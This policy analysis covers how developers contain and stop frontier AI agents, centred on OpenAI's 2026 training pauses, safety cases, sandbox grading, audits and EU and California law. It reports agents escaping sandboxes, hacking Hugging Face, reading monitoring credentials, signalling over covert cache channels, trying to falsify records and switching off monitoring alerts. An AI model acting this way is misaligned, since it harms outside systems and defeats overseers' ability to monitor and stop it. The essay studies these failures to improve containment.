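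It is hard to set the right reward for giving up. If solving a task earns 10 and giving up earns 5, an agent with a 40% chance of solving the task will quit, because trying earns only 4 on average. If giving up earns 3, the agent keeps trying, but it also keeps trying at tasks it has only a 31% chance of solving. OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward them for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding accurate reports that a task is broken avoids part of this problem, because the agent can't earn the reward by abandoning a task that is merely hard, as long as the grader can distinguish the two.

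These theories describe incentives in simple models, and a trained AI system may behave quite differently. They are a good reason to train systems to accept being stopped, but not enough to assume that a system will accept it, so the switch should work without the system's cooperation.

### Copied weights

Stops that depend on the developer's own machines work only if the model runs there. If someone has copied the weights elsewhere, or the model has copied them itself, the copy will keep running even if the developer shuts down all its data centres. The new operator chooses the runtime and can leave out the filters and monitors and retrain the model to ignore requests to stop.

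Other people control the remaining ways to stop the copy. A large model needs specialised hardware, so a cloud company might find the copy and switch it off, and websites can revoke the credentials it uses. The developer can help by telling them what to look for. But it is hard to know when the search is complete, because a copy on a disconnected disk leaves no trace until someone runs it. If there are ten copies and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each, they have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten.

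The agents in the July intrusion ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, which is why OpenAI could end their runs. Afterwards, it moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys, but several days later it found another version from the same model family. Copies are hard to track even inside one company, and much harder to track once they leave it. Protecting the weights therefore also preserves most of the other stop points.

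### The training pauses of 2026

A developer can also stop a whole programme of work. This is slow and costly, but it covers routes nobody has found yet. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It paused twice in 2026, both times by choice rather than under a legal order.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, so *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) is accurate in describing this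 as a pause in "some aspects" of training.

This pause ended in stages. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, but many workloads were still waiting. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

Raftari reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations too. It then added stronger isolation and automatic checks that can block a suspicious tool call, end the task and alert a person.

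OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI had supposedly closed such routes over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on October 1. OpenAI announced this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

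During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to keep them offline during training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

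This restart had a much better basis than the one on July 7. In July, OpenAI closed the routes that agents had already used and resumed within two days. In the autumn, it had capable attackers look for new routes before resuming, which is close to what Raftari recommends. OpenAI says its attackers found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit may still exist, as may ones that a more capable model might find.

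OpenAI also judged for itself whether the work was sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

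## How a developer can show that containment holds

OpenAI restarted its training based on its own tests, and outsiders mostly had to take its word that the new boundary would hold. Outsiders learn very little from the statement "it runs in a sandbox", because the word can mean a rule that a program can ignore or a machine with no network hardware. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in sandboxes, and so did those in Irregular's tests, where the internet connection was live from the start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

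### A claim that someone could check

To make a claim about containment checkable, a developer should specify the boundary, how capable a model it should hold against, a test, and when the claim stops applying. For the coding agent, a developer might claim that only download requests to the package registry can leave the sandbox, for any model no more skilled than the one in the test. An engineer can test this by trying to send something else. The claim stops applying when someone changes the network settings or brings in a better model.

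Since October 2026, OpenAI has required that it always be able to prevent its models in training from reaching the live internet without permission. This boundary is clear, but readers also need to know which models OpenAI has tested it against and what would make the company withdraw its assurance. OpenAI's rule of pausing whenever a severe alert stays unexplained for 30 minutes is closer to a complete claim because it treats uncertainty as a reason to pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

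A model's capability is the hardest part to state. In a proposal reported on December 1, OpenAI suggested that developers prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Knowing which sandboxes a model can break out of would be more useful for containment.

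The number of tests also limits how strong a claim can be. If 300 independent attempts to break out all fail, a developer can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing in this way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts in a row. Developers therefore need arguments about how the sandbox works as well as test results.

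### A safety case for one run

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

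Suppose a developer wants to test an unreleased model in a single 12-hour hacking exercise. The exercise runs on a small network of invented machines, and staff copy in every tool beforehand. The developer's main claim is that the model won't read or change anything outside that network, and four sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the outside is open | Connection tests from inside the sandbox, before the start and every few minutes afterwards | The tests cover only routes that someone thought of |
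| The agent can't open a route itself | The same model, under orders to get out, failed 300 times in a closed copy | The true rate could be nearly 1% per attempt, and the copy may differ from the original |
| No other run can carry anything out for the agent | Separate credentials and fresh storage for this run | Agents may find other places to leave messages, such as caches |
| If one of these fails, the run will end before it harms outsiders | A drill, timed from a planted alert to the stop | A real break-out may be harder to notice than the planted one |

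The developer stops the run and withdraws the case if a connection test gets through, the logs stop arriving, anyone changes the model or the sandbox, or a serious alert remains unexplained for 30 minutes.

Suppose reviewers are 99%, 98% and 95% confident in the first three sub-claims. The chance that at least one is false is at most 8% (1% + 2% + 5%), whether or not the sub-claims are independent. If the stop would work in nine out of ten such cases, the chance that a sub-claim is false and the stop also fails is at most 0.8%, or one in 125. That might be acceptable for a model that could do little damage outside, but not for one that could take over a hospital's network.

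These percentages are judgements, and the last one may be the weakest. An agent skilled enough to open a route might also be able to interfere with the stop, for example by using monitoring credentials like those OpenAI's agents read in July. The table could also be missing a necessary row, such as one for an engineer who connects the sandbox to the internet halfway through to fix a fault.

### OpenAI's September proposal

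On September 29, 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not the later use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI recommends that developers use checkpoints, which are saved versions of models still in training, to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could reach. It also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

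Developers would submit the safety case before training begins. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that several senior managers would review it and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

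OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. But within six weeks it had begun requiring them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which agents run must now link to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room checks whether each job may continue to get output from a model. It can cut a job off within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if the service fails, no job gets any model output.

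This improves on a document that nobody has to consult, but the link shows only that someone at OpenAI approved a case, not that the case is good. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alert was false.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's worries is that the guidelines rely on lists, presumably because a list of risks can omit an important one. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting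 attempts seems especially worthwhile because a developer could learn from them before one succeeds.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. He thinks OpenAI instead assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. No test can support an absolute guarantee, but Heelan is right that the developer should carry the burden of proof. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were bounded and OpenAI could and did pay for it. On that view, a safety case has to estimate how much damage a failure could do as well as how likely a failure is.

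### Raftari's boundary assurance

Raftari proposes a cycle in which each stage of a run must produce the evidence needed to start the next. Before the run, the team confirms that the task is solvable, tests the network routes and credentials, and has a separate agent look for unintended paths. The team also searches for real organisations that share a name with an invented target. That search might have taken a few minutes and would probably have found the company that Opus 4.7 attacked.

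During the run, equipment outside the agent's control enforces the egress limits, and preset stop conditions pause or end the work automatically. A separate check allows an action only if its type is permitted, its target is on the allowlist, its estimated risk is below a limit and the run's temporary permission is still valid. Raftari gives each condition a value of 1 or 0 and multiplies the values, so a single 0 blocks the action. If somebody forgot to close the network, this check would still refuse an unlisted target. Before restarting the run after an incident, the team needs evidence that it has dealt with the cause.

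The proposal also scores six aspects of a boundary from 0 to 1: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. The overall score is either the lowest of the six or their product, so six scores of 0.9 give either 0.9 or about 0.53 (0.9⁶). Multiplying makes sense if all six have to work. If they were independent backups and an agent had to defeat all six, layers that each failed 10% of the time would fail together once in a million times (0.1⁶). A real sandbox has some parts of each kind, so neither formula gives a reliable total.

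Raftari calls the framework conceptual, says that it "has not yet been empirically validated", and warns that some controls may be costly or make hacking tests less realistic. He also says it would count against the framework if, for example, ordinary controls did equally well at lower cost. Many of the individual measures are familiar security practice, so the main uncertainty is whether the full framework is worth its extra complexity.

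### Grades for sandboxes

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is meant to make sandboxes comparable. It divides them into seven layers, including the network boundary, credentials and audit logs. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains how the taxonomy grades the strength of enforcement in each layer.

| Strength | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
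| 1 | A convention that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, with limits that nobody can reverse once they apply |
| 4 | The absence of the resource, such as a sandbox with no network device |

The scale is a clear improvement on the word "sandbox" alone, and the project offers a program that people can run to check a product's claims. But so far, nearly all of its scores for 26 products come from reading documentation, so a vendor's description can largely determine the product's grade. The article's author is chief executive of Coder, which sells computing environments for programmers and coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in customers believing that better-built sandboxes would solve the problem. He does openly describe the taxonomy's gaps.

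He tried to grade OpenAI's test environment from public statements but mostly couldn't. He gave its network boundary a tentative 2. Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so a network boundary that failed would have met the standard for its layer. The grade also isn't tied to specific models, and a 2 may be enough to contain one model but not the next.

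TechRadar also points out that the taxonomy has no layer for responses after containment fails, such as a kill switch, and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. Its advice to combine products and take the best score in each layer also doesn't account for flaws in the components developers build around those products, since such flaws wouldn't lower any product's score. Anthropic found that its own failures came in components its engineers had built around mature products.

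### The incident that Anthropic's audit missed

Anthropic's July review of its test runs missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company disclosed the break-in on September 9. Raftari, relying on a Reuters report, writes that the July review had omitted some sessions and that Anthropic found the break-in only when it examined them. Anthropic notified the affected parties and engaged METR to investigate independently.

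The review therefore failed because its coverage was incomplete. Its reviewers could have read every transcript they had perfectly and still missed the January case. Raftari concludes that a clean result is weak evidence unless the developer can show that the transcripts are complete, the logs are intact and the search can detect what it is meant to find.

A review that finds no incidents is only weak evidence that none occurred, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a review covers 90% of runs and recognises 80% of the incidents in them, so it finds 72% of all incidents. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that exactly one incident had occurred, and otherwise none had, a clean review lowers that chance only to about 22% (0.14 ÷ 0.64). Reviewing every run with the same reviewers would lower it to about 17%, and better recognition would lower it further.

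A developer can check how many of its runs the archive covers by comparing the number of transcripts with an independent record of runs, such as bills for computing time. It can check how well reviewers recognize incidents by planting invented ones in the archive and counting how many they find. Unalterable storage, which OpenAI recommends, protects transcripts after they arrive but doesn't help with sessions that nobody recorded or included.

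### Who does the checking

Even a thorough audit needs an auditor outsiders can trust. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months, while contracted testers usually do a specific job.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The fullest | Weakest, since their employer wants to proceed | High, with the newest models to help them |
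| Contracted testers | What the contract covers | Limited, since the developer pays and can hire someone else | Often high in one speciality |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Better if they can publish freely | High, but they have to learn the company's systems |
| Public inspectors | What the developer offers or the law compels | No commercial tie to the developer | Depends on whom the government can recruit |

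On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. As described, none of these tasks mainly tests whether a sandbox holds. OpenAI's September plans for outside evaluators included assessing safety cases, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, so later assignments may cover containment.

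thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

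OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall well short of this. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can talk to, and Transluce will see only models, documents and researchers approved in advance. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. But thezvi, who welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, also finds that they will get less access than Altman promised.

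Letting a developer choose what assessors see is a particular problem for containment, because the developer won't think to show them a service whose importance it has overlooked. OpenAI's package service became dangerous because nobody had understood what agents could do with it. Assessors would do better to choose some systems and transcripts themselves. In October, METR said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

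Government testers can find flaws that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent. Its experts found two new vulnerabilities, which they first thought nobody could exploit. When they combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, it worked about half the time. CAISI did this work under a voluntary agreement, so OpenAI could have declined. Government testers can also make mistakes, as UK AISI's tests in July 2026 showed.

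### Testing a boundary safely

The most convincing test of a sandbox is to have a capable agent attack it, but if the agent succeeds, the test may cause the accident the sandbox was meant to prevent. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. OpenAI ran into this problem in the autumn, when some of the agents attacking its research environments reached the internet. The agents were following instructions, but the operator of an outside server would have had no way to know that.

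Some tests avoid the risk by using no live agent. Engineers can check connections with a simple program and test a monitor on recordings. OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The September incident was a fairer test because OpenAI had not seen it beforehand. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but by then the model was already online.

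To test a sandbox's boundary, a developer can build a closed copy of the sandbox in which every outside company is a decoy. Raftari suggests two versions, neither of which has a route to a public system. In one, researchers plant weaknesses in a sealed network and see whether the agent can combine them to get out. In the other, they tell the agent that it is offline but leave a decoy network within its reach. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it.

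The copy still needs an outer boundary, and testing that boundary raises the same problem. But the outer boundary can be much stricter, because the agent inside it has no useful work to do. It can run on separate hardware with no network connection, for a fixed time, with staff present. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. That is a serious burden if a company does it for all its training, but a modest one for a single test site.

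An air gap wouldn't stop agents inside the site from communicating with each other. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's attacking agents exchanged messages through their effect on a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs share. This was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI says it now monitors for such collaboration.

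A closed copy also goes out of date as the original changes. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously in September that thousands of researchers build and change the company's training environments. A developer would have to repeat at least the quick tests after each significant change, and the full attack whenever it has a more capable model.

Agents may recognise that the companies in the copy are decoys. This matters less than it would in a test of an agent's intentions, because the researchers can tell the agent that the site is a copy and order it to escape. The result is only a lower bound on the agent's ability to escape, since it might hold back or run out of time before finding a flaw.

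## What the law requires, and who may order a stop

In July 2026, while agents were breaking into Hugging Face, no public official could have ordered OpenAI to end its test on the spot. A judge might have done so, but only if someone outside the company had known about the test and asked for an order. AI laws mostly regulate products that people can already buy or use, but the agents that did the most damage were running in tests.

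### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the clearest rule on stopping an AI system. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the person in charge can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. "High-risk" refers to listed uses, such as sorting job applicants or managing a power grid, so a research model in a hacking exercise would not normally count. The article doesn't specify when anyone must stop a system. It also doesn't apply yet, because the EU is phasing in the Act until 2028 and the high-risk rules are among the later ones.

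Article 55 is more relevant to the incidents of 2026. It applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The article doesn't mention sandboxes or shutdown. Its duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

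The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not cover the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagrees. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

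Both readings have some support in the text. Article 55 supports the Commission's reading because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption supports the developers' reading, at least for the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, the rules would do little to help contain models, because they would begin to apply only after the sandbox had failed.

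OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its list of systemic risks includes loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. A recall would have little effect on a model that runs only in a research cluster, so the Commission would have to use a vaguer power to request safeguards after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk.

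So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to August 29 and describes two groups of them, one on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other on copyright and training data. A provider that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents because it found their voluntary statements insufficient, and that it had not established any violation.

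The reporting duty has produced at least one report. Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, and some of these agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

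### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they release it. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

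California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. SB 53 therefore deals with unreleased models more directly than the AI Act does.

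The developer writes the framework, and the law neither sets a minimum standard for a sandbox nor requires the developer to be able to shut a model down. A July 2025 draft, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the legislature dropped this requirement before passing the bill. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a way to shut a model down before they began training it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says choosing the narrower one was a mistake.

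Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's rules on frameworks and reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €500 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53, including the loss of liability provisions, to lobbying by the technology industry.

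The public also learns little from the reports. Incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. These limits protect companies that disclose weaknesses in their systems, but they also mean that someone whose server an agent has entered can't use the law to find out what happened.

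### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to apply to any of the incidents described here. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on sandboxes, though the audit's value would depend partly on how good those rules are.

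These state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, all of which California opposed.

The federal government has mostly relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Duball calls the accord a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. No court can enforce it, and it gives no official the power to stop a test. But a company that publicly promises controls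 and doesn't use them could face a claim for deceiving its customers.

Earlier that month, the lawmakers behind the three state laws had asked the leading developers to negotiate a different kind of agreement, one that set a common pace of development and had third parties verify it. They proposed this as a stopgap because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Whether the intrusion was a reportable incident

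All three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 defines four kinds, and the Hugging Face intrusion clearly fits none of the first three.

| What counts under SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | Agents took data and credentials, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property | The known damage is far smaller |
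| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without any known injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, which sounds like deceiving the developer, but they were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Officials would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They could reasonably decide that it did, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human supervision as one of the ways a catastrophe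 could happen.

Pho reports that the state decided the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is "far from clear" whether the three state laws required a report. The state's reading seems somewhat better, because there is little evidence that the agents set out to deceive OpenAI itself. Still, the result is odd for a law about dangerous AI, since about 700 agents had attacked another company and OpenAI did not notice for days.

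A later discovery may fit the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether this was a critical safety incident depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger the incident revealed.

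The EU has a lower threshold for serious incidents. The AI Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion with administrator access to Hugging Face's clusters would probably meet the Code's definition, however the dispute over the test exemption is resolved.

The deadlines made little difference in this case because OpenAI announced the intrusion on July 21, two days after detecting the activity on July 19. If either duty applied, OpenAI would have had until July 24 under the Code's five-day limit and until August 3 under SB 53. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

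A report on the earlier warnings would have been more useful. If a law had required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, even when they caused no harm, officials would have heard about the forbidden internet access of late May by about May 29. That was 43 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Officials would still have had to see why the access mattered, which OpenAI's own responders did not.

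SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the department to review the definition of an incident.

### Computer-intrusion law

A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and California has a similar law. Using exposed credentials to copy a company's private repositories fits that description well.

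The word "intentionally" makes prosecution difficult. An agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access. No public evidence suggests that anyone did. The agents wrote that they knew Hugging Face was out of scope, but courts have no settled way to treat a model's text as the company's intention.

Prosecutors could point to the warnings that OpenAI's staff had before July. Letting the tests continue might show carelessness, perhaps even recklessness, but not an intention to enter another company's systems. The argument for intent would be stronger if an agent had already entered someone else's systems and the developer then restarted a test without changing the sandbox.

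Victims can sue under the federal law if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face could probably show losses of that size from rebuilding its machines alone, but it would face the same problem of proving intent. An ordinary negligence claim would be easier in that respect, since Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

### The investigations and California's lawsuit

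The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and other developers. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said then that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release.

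On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone meant to break into a computer. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The other claim is public nuisance, conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state has to weigh the possible harm against the social value of the testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

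The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state filed its suit. The total is based on a much broader definition of losing control than the one in SB 53, and it is not a count of successful attacks. None of the incidents would be a reportable loss of control under that law unless one of the unpublished cases injured somebody.

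OpenAI says that within 20 minutes, a person was reviewing the breach in the September 20 training run. The state alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both could be true if the reviewer took two hours to act, in which case the weak point was again the decision to stop.

The two sides also seem to disagree about who discovered the July intrusion. OpenAI says in its technical report that its response began with an alert from its own systems on July 19. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The difference could matter in other cases because the 15 days under SB 53 start when the developer discovers an incident.

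The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has been transparent and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The second point is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and AISI have had incidents too, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

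The fines would be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $3.5 million (700 × 2 × $2,500). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state objects to, which could be far more than the fines. The most important request for containment is an injunction. A judge could use it to forbid certain tests until OpenAI meets set conditions, and could punish the company for ignoring the order.

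### Who could have ordered a halt

Several parties had some power to stop the agents in July, but the ones with the most legal authority knew the least.

| Who | Power in July 2026 | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers | Complete control of their own tests | Warnings from late May onwards |
| Any company hosting OpenAI's machines | Whatever its contract allowed | Nothing, as far as is publicly known |
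| Hugging Face | Control of its own systems, and the right to ask a court for an order | That it had an intruder, but not whose |
| California's attorney general | The right to ask a court for an order | Nothing public linked OpenAI to the attack until July 21 |
| European Commission | No enforcement powers until August 2 | OpenAI told it shortly before July 21 |

The intrusion ended on July 13, before any official heard that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An order could still have prevented a repeat, since OpenAI did not finish shutting down the models involved until the end of the month.

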